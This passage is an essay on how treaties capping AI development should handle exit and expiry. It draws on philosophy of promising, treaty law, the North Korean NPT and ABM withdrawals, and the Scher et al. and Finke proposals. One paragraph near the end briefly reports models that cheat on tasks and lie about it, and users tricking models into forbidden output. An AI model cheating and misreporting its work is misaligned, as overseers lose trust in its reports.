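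Marušić argues that people can settle what they will do either by predicting it from the evidence or by deciding what is worth doing, and that they should decide when the matter is up to them. Suppose a runner has an 80 percent chance of winning a place in a marathon by lottery and, judging by his record, an 80 percent chance of running it if he gets one. An observer would put his overall chance of running at 64 percent. But the runner can't treat the two figures alike, because he doesn't control the lottery, while giving up would be his own choice. If he talks about giving up as a risk he faces, he is disguising a choice as bad luck. His record still matters, because it shows how hard the task will be and how much he needs to prepare. In *Promising against the Evidence* (2013), Marušić concludes that good reasons for doing something can make it rational to believe that one will do it, even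 when the evidence points the other way.

This makes it suspicious for a government to predict its own departure. If B's leaders say they will "probably" leave once they have caught up, they are treating their own future decision as if they had no control over it. Marušić would presumably tell them to decide now whether the cap will still be worth keeping then. They can promise to stay if it will be, and otherwise they already intend to leave and should say so.

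But A's ministers may lose the next election, and they don't control what their successors do, so they can honestly treat it more like the lottery. A ruler who expects to be in office for another twenty years has less justification for doing so.

The main objection to Marušić concerns the person who receives the promise. D'Cruz and Kalef (2015), in *Promising to Try*, argue that responsible people promise less when the evidence is against them, because they care whether others will be let down. Someone with an unreliable car should promise only to try to be at the station at five, so that his friend can consider taking a taxi. Marušić's own example is a woman who promises to wait for a partner going to war, although many people break such promises. D'Cruz and Kalef reply that she may have a plan or a relationship that sets her apart from those people, in which case the evidence doesn't really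 count against her. If she has neither, she would be irresponsible to invite her partner to rely on her. *The Promising Puzzle* similarly concludes that promising against the evidence is always morally problematic, but that people often have better evidence than it seems.

Marušić thinks a promise to try sounds hollow when success is up to the person promising. Few people would be reassured by a partner who promised to try to be faithful. It is also unclear what would count as keeping such a promise.

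For treaties, the objection seems stronger than the theory. A may stop building data centres because of B's promise, so it matters a great deal to A whether that promise is a reliable sign of what B will do. Marušić holds that we can take another person at their word without treating it as evidence. This may describe trust between partners well, but rival states would be reckless to trust each other this way. He is right, however, that a promise to "try" to keep to the cap would be too vague to be much use.

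A treaty can avoid both problems by making the promise narrower. B could promise to keep to the cap until six months after it gives notice of leaving. It could make this promise sincerely while being certain that it will leave in the third year. Similarly, Ben could promise to feed the cat and to phone two days before he stops.

### Kant's ban on secret reservations

In the first article of *On Perpetual Peace*, in Ian Johnston's translation (2012), Kant denies that a peace treaty is valid if it contains "a secret reservation of some matter for a future war". He was willing to let states reach a just order gradually, but he allowed no delay in meeting this requirement. He had in mind governments too exhausted to go on fighting that keep quiet about their old claims while waiting for the first good opportunity to pursue them. Such a treaty would only be a truce, which suspends the fighting,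 whereas peace ends all hostilities. He thought that a real peace treaty cancels every existing cause of war, including any unknown to both sides that a clever researcher might later find in the archives.

B's plan in the secret-exit pact is this kind of reservation, except that it concerns a race rather than a war. But Kant objects to a truce falsely presented as a peace, so his objection may not apply to a truce that everyone calls a truce. He also forbids states at war to break the terms of a surrender, because enemies who couldn't trust each other at all could never make peace. Armies that agree on a surrender are still at war, so he must have thought an agreement can bind people who have not made peace.

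A and B can therefore agree honestly to an openly temporary cap, and it can bind them fully until it ends. But it would be dishonest to tell their voters that the cap had ended the AI race.

In an appendix to the same essay, Kant proposes a test of publicity, under which an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if it depends on secrecy. One of his examples is a ruler who makes a promise to another state but reserves the right to break it if his state's survival is at stake. Kant thought that if the ruler announced this, other states would avoid him or unite against him. Contrary to this prediction, governments have signed many modern treaties that openly let a party leave when its supreme interests are in danger. Such clauses therefore seem acceptable by Kant's test.

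### What treaty law requires of a party that wants to leave

The main rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969. (The United States signed it but never ratified it. It nevertheless accepts much of the Convention as customary law, which binds states without their signature.) Suppose B wants to leave the pact in the third year. Its lawyers would work through four articles:

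1. Under Article 26, a treaty in force is binding, and the parties must carry it out in good faith. This is as true of a treaty with a week left as of one with twenty years left.
2. Under Article 54, B may leave in whatever way the pact provides, or at any time if A consents.
3. If the pact has no rule about leaving, B needs the implied permission that Article 56 recognises. It must then give at least twelve months' notice, which is longer than A's whole lead in AI.
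4. Failing all this, B can try to show under Article 62 that circumstances have fundamentally changed.

Article 62 excludes changes that the parties foresaw, such as B's catching up. It also requires that the circumstances that changed were an essential basis of the parties' consent, that the change radically transforms what they still have to do under the treaty, and that it does not result from a breach by the state that wants to leave. B would probably also fail the condition about obligations, because its obligation is still to stay under the cap.

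Judges have applied these conditions strictly. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary declared the treaty over in 1992, citing among other things the end of communism and new knowledge about the environment. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 1997, holding that the new environmental knowledge had not been completely unforeseen and that the parties could have used the treaty's own clauses to adapt to it.

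Finke suggests that Article 62 might apply to an AI agreement if a state outside it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. But if the negotiators had discussed this possibility, their governments could hardly claim later that they hadn't foreseen it. Governments that think more carefully about the future before they sign are therefore less able to rely on Article 62.

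So parties that foresee a shift in power have a strong reason to write down what will happen when it comes. A has little power to make B stay, even if A omits a lawful exit in the hope of keeping B in the pact. If B must choose between terms it no longer accepts and leaving unlawfully, it may well leave, and a state that is breaking the law anyway has less reason to give notice.

John Stuart Mill made a similar argument in his 1870 essay "Treaty Obligations", reprinted in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XXI*. Russia had just renounced the supposedly permanent limits on its Black Sea fleet that it had accepted in 1856, after losing the Crimean War. Mill proposed that nations should not impose conditions that nobody could reasonably expect the other side to keep, and should make treaties only for a limited number of years. He guessed, plausibly, that Russia would probably have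 kept to a treaty of twenty or even twenty-five years, because a country is more likely to comply if it can look forward to a lawful release.

Mill thought it less immoral to announce that one will break a promise than to break it secretly while the other side relies on it. But he didn't excuse Russia, which he thought should first have tried hard to get everyone's consent, even at some sacrifice to itself. The Spectator, replying to letters in which Mill had defended related views, objected that nations must have some binding way to record their obligations. A treaty for a term of years largely meets this objection, because it is fully binding until the term ends.

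### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

A written exit clause doesn't prevent disputes about whether a party has used it properly. Under Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a member may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the United Nations Security Council three months' notice and say what the events are.

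North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. By early 1993, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency suspected that it had separated more plutonium than it had reported, and they asked to see more sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it was withdrawing. It cited a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea and alleged that the inspectors were biased. After talks with the United States, it suspended the notice on 11 June, a day before the three-month notice period ended.

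On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced its "automatic and immediate" withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Because it was reviving its 1993 notice of withdrawal, it considered that it owed the other members only one more day's notice. The *Official Statement of the Government of The DPR of Korea on Withdraw* (2003) complained that the United States had included North Korea in an "axis of evil" and made it a target for a pre-emptive nuclear attack. It also declared that North Korea had no intention of producing nuclear weapons, but North Korea tested one in October 2006.

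George Bunn and Roland Timerbaev, who helped negotiate the NPT for the United States and the Soviet Union, argue in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005) that North Korea's reasons did not satisfy the withdrawal clause. The military exercises were routine, and the United States had already removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. North Korea could not rely on its complaints about the "axis of evil" while also relying on its 1993 notice to avoid another three months' wait, because that notice did not include them. Bunn and Timerbaev also say that biased inspections would have been unrelated to the treaty's subject, which is less convincing because inspections are how the treaty's members check that it is working.

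The lawyer Frederic Kirgis was more cautious in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (2003). He points out that the clause lets each member decide for itself whether its supreme interests are in danger. A member arguably has to decide in good faith, but the treaty provides no way to establish whether it did. The missing notice might not invalidate the withdrawal either, because members promise to give notice, but the text doesn't clearly make it a condition of leaving. In theory, a state that could show the short notice harmed it could claim compensation.

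Nearly all of this criticism concerned North Korea's departure. The UN Secretary-General stressed the importance of keeping to treaties, and the head of the IAEA asked North Korea to reverse its decision, according to documents collected by the Acronym Institute (2003), a disarmament research group. When the United States sought a Security Council statement that April, China and Russia blocked it. The institute also reported continuing confusion about whether North Korea was still a party to the treaty.

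North Korea, on the other hand, attacked the legitimacy of the arrangement. It said that the United States was using the NPT to disarm it and destroy its system of government, and that the IAEA was America's servant. But it was complaining about how others were using the treaty, and did not claim that the treaty's rules had never deserved anyone's acceptance.

### The United States and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

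The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles, so that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could hope to start a nuclear war and escape retaliation. It had no end date, but a clause much like the NPT's allowed withdrawal with six months' notice.

President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. In a statement that Finke quotes, Bush argued that the treaty made it harder for the government to protect Americans against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks" and that the world had changed since the Soviet Union collapsed.

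President Putin accepted that the treaty allowed withdrawal and said the decision had not surprised him, but he called it a mistake. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. In the United States, 32 members of the House of Representatives sued Bush, arguing that he needed Congress's consent to leave. A judge dismissed the case in December 2002.

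Here too, the critics objected to the departure, questioning whether it was wise and whether the president had the power to order it. They generally wanted the treaty to continue. Bush, by contrast, criticised the treaty itself as a product of a vanished world. On Williams's account, Bush's complaint is about legitimacy, because a justification that made sense in 1972 could have stopped making sense by 2001. But it doesn't imply that the treaty lacked authority in 1972, or that it lost its authority simply because someone might one day leave it.

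The critics in both cases predictably defended the treaty, since anyone who complains that a state left a treaty improperly assumes that the treaty was binding. So a bitter dispute about an exit is poor evidence that the agreement was illegitimate.

When an agreement lacks legitimacy, people tend to side with the state that leaves it. Mill gives the example of Prussia and Austria, whose treaties with Napoleon obliged them to fight for him. They had submitted to the treaties because he could otherwise have overrun them, and in 1813 they attacked him. Mill asks whether any impartial person blamed them.

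The American exit went more smoothly than the North Korean one, and notice was probably one reason. Russia had six months to prepare, and in May 2002, before the notice period ended, the two countries signed a new treaty to reduce their nuclear weapons. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of notice, because North Korea had also expelled inspectors and was on its way to building a bomb, which would have alarmed its neighbours however long it had waited.

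### Why openness matters more than length

Suppose B leaves after three years in both the expected-exit pact and the secret-exit pact. Each year of the pact is worth 3 units to A. A loses 10 units when B leaves unless it has spent 1 unit a year keeping spare data centres ready. In the expected-exit pact, A knows to prepare, so it gains 9 units, spends 3 and ends up with 6. In the secret-exit pact, A sees no need to prepare, so it gains 9 units, loses 10 and ends up 1 unit worse off than if it had never signed.

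A long deception can be worth more to A than a short, honest pact without being more legitimate. If B waits six years before carrying out its secret plan, A gains 18 units and loses 10, ending up with 8, compared with 6 from three honest years. But A accepted the secret-exit pact because it believed B meant to stay, which was false on the first day, and B's six years of compliance don't change that. In the expected-exit pact, A's reasons for signing already allow for B's departure, so they remain good reasons when B leaves.

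The best defence of secrecy is that A might refuse to sign if it knew B's intentions, and that a dishonest pact could be safer for everyone than an unrestrained race. D'Cruz and Kalef allow one exception, in which a child will jump from a burning building only if a parent promises to catch her, and the parent may promise this without being sure of succeeding. This exception doesn't cover B, because the parent intends to catch the child, whereas B intends to walk away. In the running example, A signs the expected-exit pact knowingly, so B had no need to lie. If A would have refused, B's lie might still have prevented a catastrophe, but A would have had no say in a risk that its own people would bear.

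The law also treats the two pacts differently, because only the secret-exit pact might involve fraud. Under Article 49 of the Vienna Convention, a state can treat its consent as invalid if another state obtained it by fraud. This might apply if B's negotiators assured A that B would stay, though A would have to prove what B was planning at the time. It is less clear that silence would count as fraud. A would also need to act once it found out, because under Article 45 a state can lose the right to complain if it learns the facts and carries on as before.

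A known exit date can tempt both sides to defect early, but B can withhold the date and still be open about expecting to leave. A notice period then gives A time to react. Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long.

A notice rule also helps with a harder case, in which B signs sincerely but changes its mind in the second year. Once it does, A is relying on something B knows to be false. B could otherwise tell itself for months that the decision wasn't quite final, but the rule requires it to tell A at least four months before it exceeds the cap.

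## Proposed AI agreements and how they would end

No government has signed the treaty for which Finke recommends four months' notice. The United States and China have not yet agreed on any binding limit, so either could now start a larger training run without telling the other. Researchers have proposed agreements that would end in different ways. One would last until scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe to build, while another would lapse after five years unless the parties had settled what "safe" means.

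### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, their governments agreed only to hold talks about AI. Officials held the first session in September during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). That month the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, adds that Trump had resisted calls to slow AI down because he thought a slowdown would help China catch up.

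Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and on a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

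The negotiators were short of time and left the details for November, according to 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The governments still had to settle fairly basic details: what counts as a major risk, which incidents they must report and how quickly, and what happens if one fails to report.

Much of this was still open in mid-November. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before companies deploy them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

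Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. The next day, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi asked for AI to remain under human control, but doesn't mention military decisions or any limit on AI development.

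It's unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Gilad Abiri's 24 November opinion piece in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as scheduled for that month. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The two governments have agreed to contact each other in an emergency, but haven't yet agreed what counts as one. The arrangement needs little justification because it doesn't stop anyone from doing anything. It also has no end date, but that matters much less than it would for a cap, since a government that stopped taking part would lose some information and gain no new freedom to build.

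This is roughly the policy of talking without signing that the R Street Institute recommended in May 2026.

### A halt without an end date

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a far stricter agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think AI developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before building it.

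The proposed agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. People could go on using existing AI systems. Since better algorithms could make up for the missing compute, the agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about half a million dollars in total in 2025, would have to keep it at a monitored site.

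An executive council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues expect these two to bring in nearly every other country by offering security and access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, imposing sanctions. If a state outside the agreement started work on superintelligence, the coalition would be prepared to disrupt the project.

The agreement would have unlimited duration, and Scher and colleagues say the halt might last for decades. Finke quotes three of their conditions for ending it. Scientists would need an "established consensus" that methods for aligning superintelligence work, governments would need strong controls on the misuse and spread of AI, and there would have to be a single, globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously.

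These conditions are sensible, but the last one could give a single state an effective veto over ending the agreement. Finke points out that if a particular state had to take part in the global project before the agreement could end, that state could keep the agreement in force by staying out. A government that was comfortable under the halt could do this even if every scientist thought the danger had passed.

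A state that wants to leave before then must give twelve months' notice and assure the others that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves.

It's debatable whether this is a right to leave at all. Suppose B gives notice because it wants to train a system above the threshold. Under an ordinary withdrawal clause, it could do so as soon as the notice period ended, much as the United States was free to build missile defences once it had left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Under this agreement, B can leave only after showing that it can't train such a system.

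B might have other reasons to leave. For example, it could suspect inspectors of stealing military secrets and want them out of its data centres. But the obvious way to assure the others that it couldn't build dangerous AI would be to let inspectors check, or to give up its chips.

There is still a good argument for the clause. If B built a system that nobody could control, people in every other country would share the risk, so whether to accept it can't be entirely up to B. Scher and colleagues evidently see the halt as more like a speed limit than a club that members can leave, because they would enforce it against states that never joined.

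But a speed limit comes from a government that drivers usually have other reasons to obey. The coalition is a group of states, and it would be using or threatening force against a country that had withdrawn its consent. It could no longer appeal to that country's agreement, so it would have to justify the ban by the danger alone, as A and B must justify the chip rule to State C.

The withdrawal clause would also affect members unequally in practice. If a small country gave notice, the coalition could cut off its chip supply until the coalition was satisfied. If the United States gave notice, it's hard to see who could make it give up its data centres. The right to leave would therefore be weakest for the states that had the least influence over the terms. It would be more honest to replace the clause with a statement that members may leave the organisation but the ban applies to everyone.

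### Five years and a list of conditions

Finke asks how governments should decide when to loosen a cap. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveyed specifies what would have to be true for it to have done its job and end. Their exit terms mostly cover a member that wants to leave early, so anyone drafting a condition for loosening an AI cap has little to copy from.

He judges possible conditions by four criteria:

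- Accuracy is how well the condition tracks whether AI has really become safe to develop, even when companies are trying to get it declared safe and others are trying to prevent that.
- Verifiability is whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met.
- Preservation of sovereignty is how much freedom governments keep to change their minds. If they keep too little, he expects them to cheat.
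- Precedent is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

His ratings are as follows.

| Condition for loosening or ending the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the cap stays unless all agree to end it | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A member withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
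| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| The parties write the condition later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with problems such as cyberattacks and mass unemployment. A preparedness condition might require a highly capable AI system whose outputs researchers can fully explain, or one with a mathematical proof that it won't cause certain harms. It might also require each government to submit a plan for dealing with sudden job losses.

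Some of the ratings look generous. For example, a lack of incidents gets a medium score for accuracy, although Finke himself thinks it is weak evidence that can be manipulated.

The weights matter as much as the scores. Finke puts accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order depends on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds that the Cuban Missile Crisis would have led to nuclear war at one in three or worse. Governments that frightened will accept inspectors and untried rules. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that at least one government isn't that frightened yet, and a less worried government would presumably care more about keeping its freedom.

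Progress in preparedness should be the best condition by Finke's own ranking, since it's the only one with a high score for accuracy. But nobody can yet say how much progress would be enough, so he recommends a cap that lasts five years, during which a new organisation proposes the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties accept them, the cap rises in steps as the conditions are met. If they can't agree, they may extend the cap by two years or let it end.

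Finke's proposal is modeled on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. The convention's members weren't certain enough to commit to specific cuts in emissions, so they committed to research, and binding limits followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI moves so much faster than ozone depletion, Finke would set the limits first and have the parties work out later when to lift them.

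During the five years, a state could withdraw over extraordinary events with four months' notice. Roughly seven in ten of the 86 agreements in a study Finke cites have longer notice periods. The clause is there mainly in case a country outside the agreement gets close to building frontier AI. If no such country existed, he would leave the clause out.

The weak point of Finke's plan is disagreement between the parties. Suppose that in year four B decides to race. It can reject every condition the organisation proposes and then refuse an extension, and the cap ends without B having to break a rule or find an extraordinary event. A deadlock therefore favours whoever wants to build. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement of unlimited duration, under which the same refusals would keep the cap in place and so favour whoever wants to wait.

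Finke suggests that approval by only some members could be enough to move to the next phase. This would help if Belgium were delaying the move, but not in a pact that depends on two states. The two states could instead make the two-year extension automatic unless both reject it. B would then have to wait until year seven and would have a reason to negotiate over the conditions in the meantime.

### How much time is enough

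Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote two essays on the subject in September and November 2026. He backs pacing but rejects a pause, and he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead.

Some arithmetic shows how much time that allows. Suppose State A leads by seven months and slows to half speed on its own, while B carries on as before. The lead lasts fourteen months. In that time A makes seven months' worth of progress, so it has gained seven months. If A slows to three-quarters speed, the lead lasts 28 months and A makes 21 months' worth of progress, which again gains seven. If A stops completely, B draws level after seven months. However A spreads the slowdown, it gets the same seven months. (It gets somewhat more if B makes progress partly by copying A, because then B slows down too.)

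Scher and colleagues similarly estimate that the United States could gain about six months by pausing alone. If China paused as well but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Gaining decades is possible only if nearly every country takes part.

A government that paces AI development alone has less to justify to other countries, because it isn't restricting anyone there. It still has to justify limiting its own AI company while competitors in B face no limits. The minister could say that the country is using its lead to work on safety. But that reason no longer applies once the lead is gone, so one-sided pacing is temporary even if no one sets an end date.

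The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland, thinks much more time is needed. In December 2026 it called for a pause followed by years of slowdown under an international agreement. The slowdown would replace the pause, which is the easiest kind of ending for people who have to rely on the rules, provided the replacement takes effect.

An American-only pause might not leave enough time to negotiate an agreement. The United States would have about seven months, and the talks that led to the first nuclear limits between Washington and Moscow took two and a half years. A pause would have an advantage over pacing in these talks because it is easier to check. Inspectors can probably tell whether a data centre is training anything more easily than they can tell whether it is running at three-quarters speed or full speed.

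The dispute isn't mainly about whether AI is dangerous. Scher and colleagues report that Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that they would prefer a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

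The two camps disagree partly about how hard the safety problem is. Scher and colleagues argue that developers still can't solve much easier versions of it. Users can still trick leading models into producing forbidden output, and some models cheat on their tasks and lie about it despite their developers' efforts to stop them. If years of work haven't solved these problems, another seven months seems unlikely to solve the harder ones. But seven months might matter a good deal if researchers are already close, or if the main need is to finish tests that companies would otherwise skip. Nobody knows which view is right, so a government that commits to seven months is relying on the more optimistic one.

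The other disagreement is about China. The R Street Institute opposes signing any agreement because it fears China would withdraw, as Japan did from the naval treaty. Wagman argued in September 2026 that an agreement can work without trust.

Wagman's claim is plausible for the period when a pact is in force. Scher and colleagues design their agreement for parties that don't trust each other. The United States and China would each do their own checking, by tracking new chips from the factory and monitoring how existing ones are used, so neither would need to believe the other's promises about the cap.

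Inspectors can count B's chips, but they can't tell whether B plans to leave in the third year, because its data centres may look exactly like those of a state that plans to stay. Good inspections still limit what B can gain from such a plan, because A would notice the first large training run. The parties therefore don't have to trust each other about what is happening now, but they need some other protection against what happens later, such as a notice period or spare capacity of their own.

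### Two proposals and five questions

The earlier sections suggest five questions to ask about any agreement that people expect to end. The table gives rough answers for the two most detailed proposals.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Is it acceptable now to those under it? | The cap probably is; the research ban is doubtful | Probably, except to outsiders |
| Is it secure enough for its task? | Yes, if the United States and China both stay | Only if dangerous AI needs more compute than the cap allows |
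| Is it free of lock-in? | No | Mostly |
| Is it open about its end? | Yes about how long it may last, no about leaving | Yes |
| Is the time put to use? | Nothing ensures it | Partly, but late |

Under the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, a government would have to tell its AI companies that they can't train anything close to today's best systems, possibly for decades. It could point out that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around one in ten. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Most evidently thought the chance was lower, but Williams's test doesn't require everyone to agree, and governments close bridges over much smaller risks. A company could think the cap too strict and still see why a government would impose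 it.

The research ban is harder to defend. It would forbid a mathematician to work on certain algorithms in her own office, and enforcing it would require interviews and informers. Citizens of a free country might accept this in an emergency, but a ban that may last for decades is hard to present as an emergency measure. A narrow public list of forbidden topics, which an independent court could shorten, would make the ban more acceptable. New evidence could also settle whether the ban is justified. If most researchers came to think that the risk was one in ten thousand, the whole justification would fail, even if the agreement's terms stayed the same.

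Finke's cap is easier to justify because it restricts less. He imagines a limit close to the size of current frontier training runs, which would bind a handful of companies and would not restrict research. His version has a problem with countries outside the agreement, though, because he assumes that NATO members and China would sign and then pressure everyone else. Giving those other countries a say in the conditions for relaxing the cap would partly fix this. The council in the other proposal has a worse version of this problem, because it starts with two members and its founders want only a few states to be able to change the rules.

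But the milder plan provides less security, because AI would go on improving under the cap. Kimi K2 Thinking's lead over the first GPT-4 suggests that the improvement could be large. If five years of such progress could produce a system that nobody can control, the cap could fail even if all the parties kept to it. They could compensate by lowering the cap every year or by restricting research as well, but either change would make the plan harder for the companies and the mathematician to accept.

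Enforcement is also weaker in Finke's scenario, where cheating mainly damages a state's reputation. The four months' notice gives the other side enough time to build a data centre, but not nearly enough to finish a programme of safety research. It protects the parties against falling behind when the pact collapses, but leaves everyone exposed to the risks of what they then build.

The plan by Scher and colleagues does much better here because its thresholds are low, it covers algorithms as well as chips, and its inspectors would be watching from the start. They believe it would have been enough to prevent superintelligence if governments had adopted it in 2025, though they warn that progress in AI could weaken it. The agreement would still depend on the United States and China both choosing to stay, because nobody could hold either of them to it.

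The unlimited halt does worst on lock-in. It has no date at which its supporters must make their case again, and it could also freeze the present ranking of states. The United States would keep using the better systems it already has, while China would be forbidden to do the research that might close the gap. Scher and colleagues describe their plan as giving up the American lead, but a Chinese negotiator might well see it as preserving what remains of that lead. If Goldstein and Salib are right that China won't accept permanent second place, this could prevent the deal.

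Governments can lift even an unlimited ban if it proves to be a mistake, but they may get no second chance with a superintelligence that has escaped their control. That is a reason to prefer the ban to no agreement, but not a reason to leave it without review. The verdict would change if the council had to renew the ban every five years by a public vote, with states outside the council taking part. Finke's plan already has something similar, because the cap ends if nobody acts. The main danger in his plan is that his organisation would propose conditions that nobody could ever meet, and both sides would accept them because the cap had come to suit them.

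Finke's agreement is open about when it ends and how long an extension can last. But without agreed conditions, the cap can't last beyond year seven, and knowing the last year tempts both sides to start racing early. Agreeing on conditions would weaken that temptation by making the end date uncertain, which gives the parties a reason unrelated to safety to settle the conditions early.

Scher and colleagues say openly that their proposed halt might last for decades, so a state that signs can't later complain about its length. But the withdrawal clause is misleading, because it offers small states a freedom to leave that they wouldn't really have. Rewriting it would have no drawback except perhaps the loss of a few signatories.

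Both proposals handle the last question least well. Under the unlimited halt, researchers could keep studying existing systems, and the conditions for ending it are known from the first day, at least in outline. But governments would have no deadline forcing them to fund this work. If ministers lost interest, the halt would continue, and people would be giving up the benefits of better AI and getting only delay in return.

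Finke's conditions for lifting the cap could make better use of companies' self-interest. A company that wants the cap lifted will spend money on meeting the conditions, so if they require systems that researchers can explain, the companies keenest to build will pay for some of the safety research. However, the organisation might not finish its proposals until year five, and until then companies won't know what to work towards. The organisation could publish a draft in the first year and correct it later.

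The two governments could start working out when to relax a cap before they agree to one. Bessent wants the US-China dialogue to discuss how to assess advanced models before deployment, and Caixin's commentator thinks the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. If the governments agreed on such tests, they would have a first draft of the condition for relaxing a cap.
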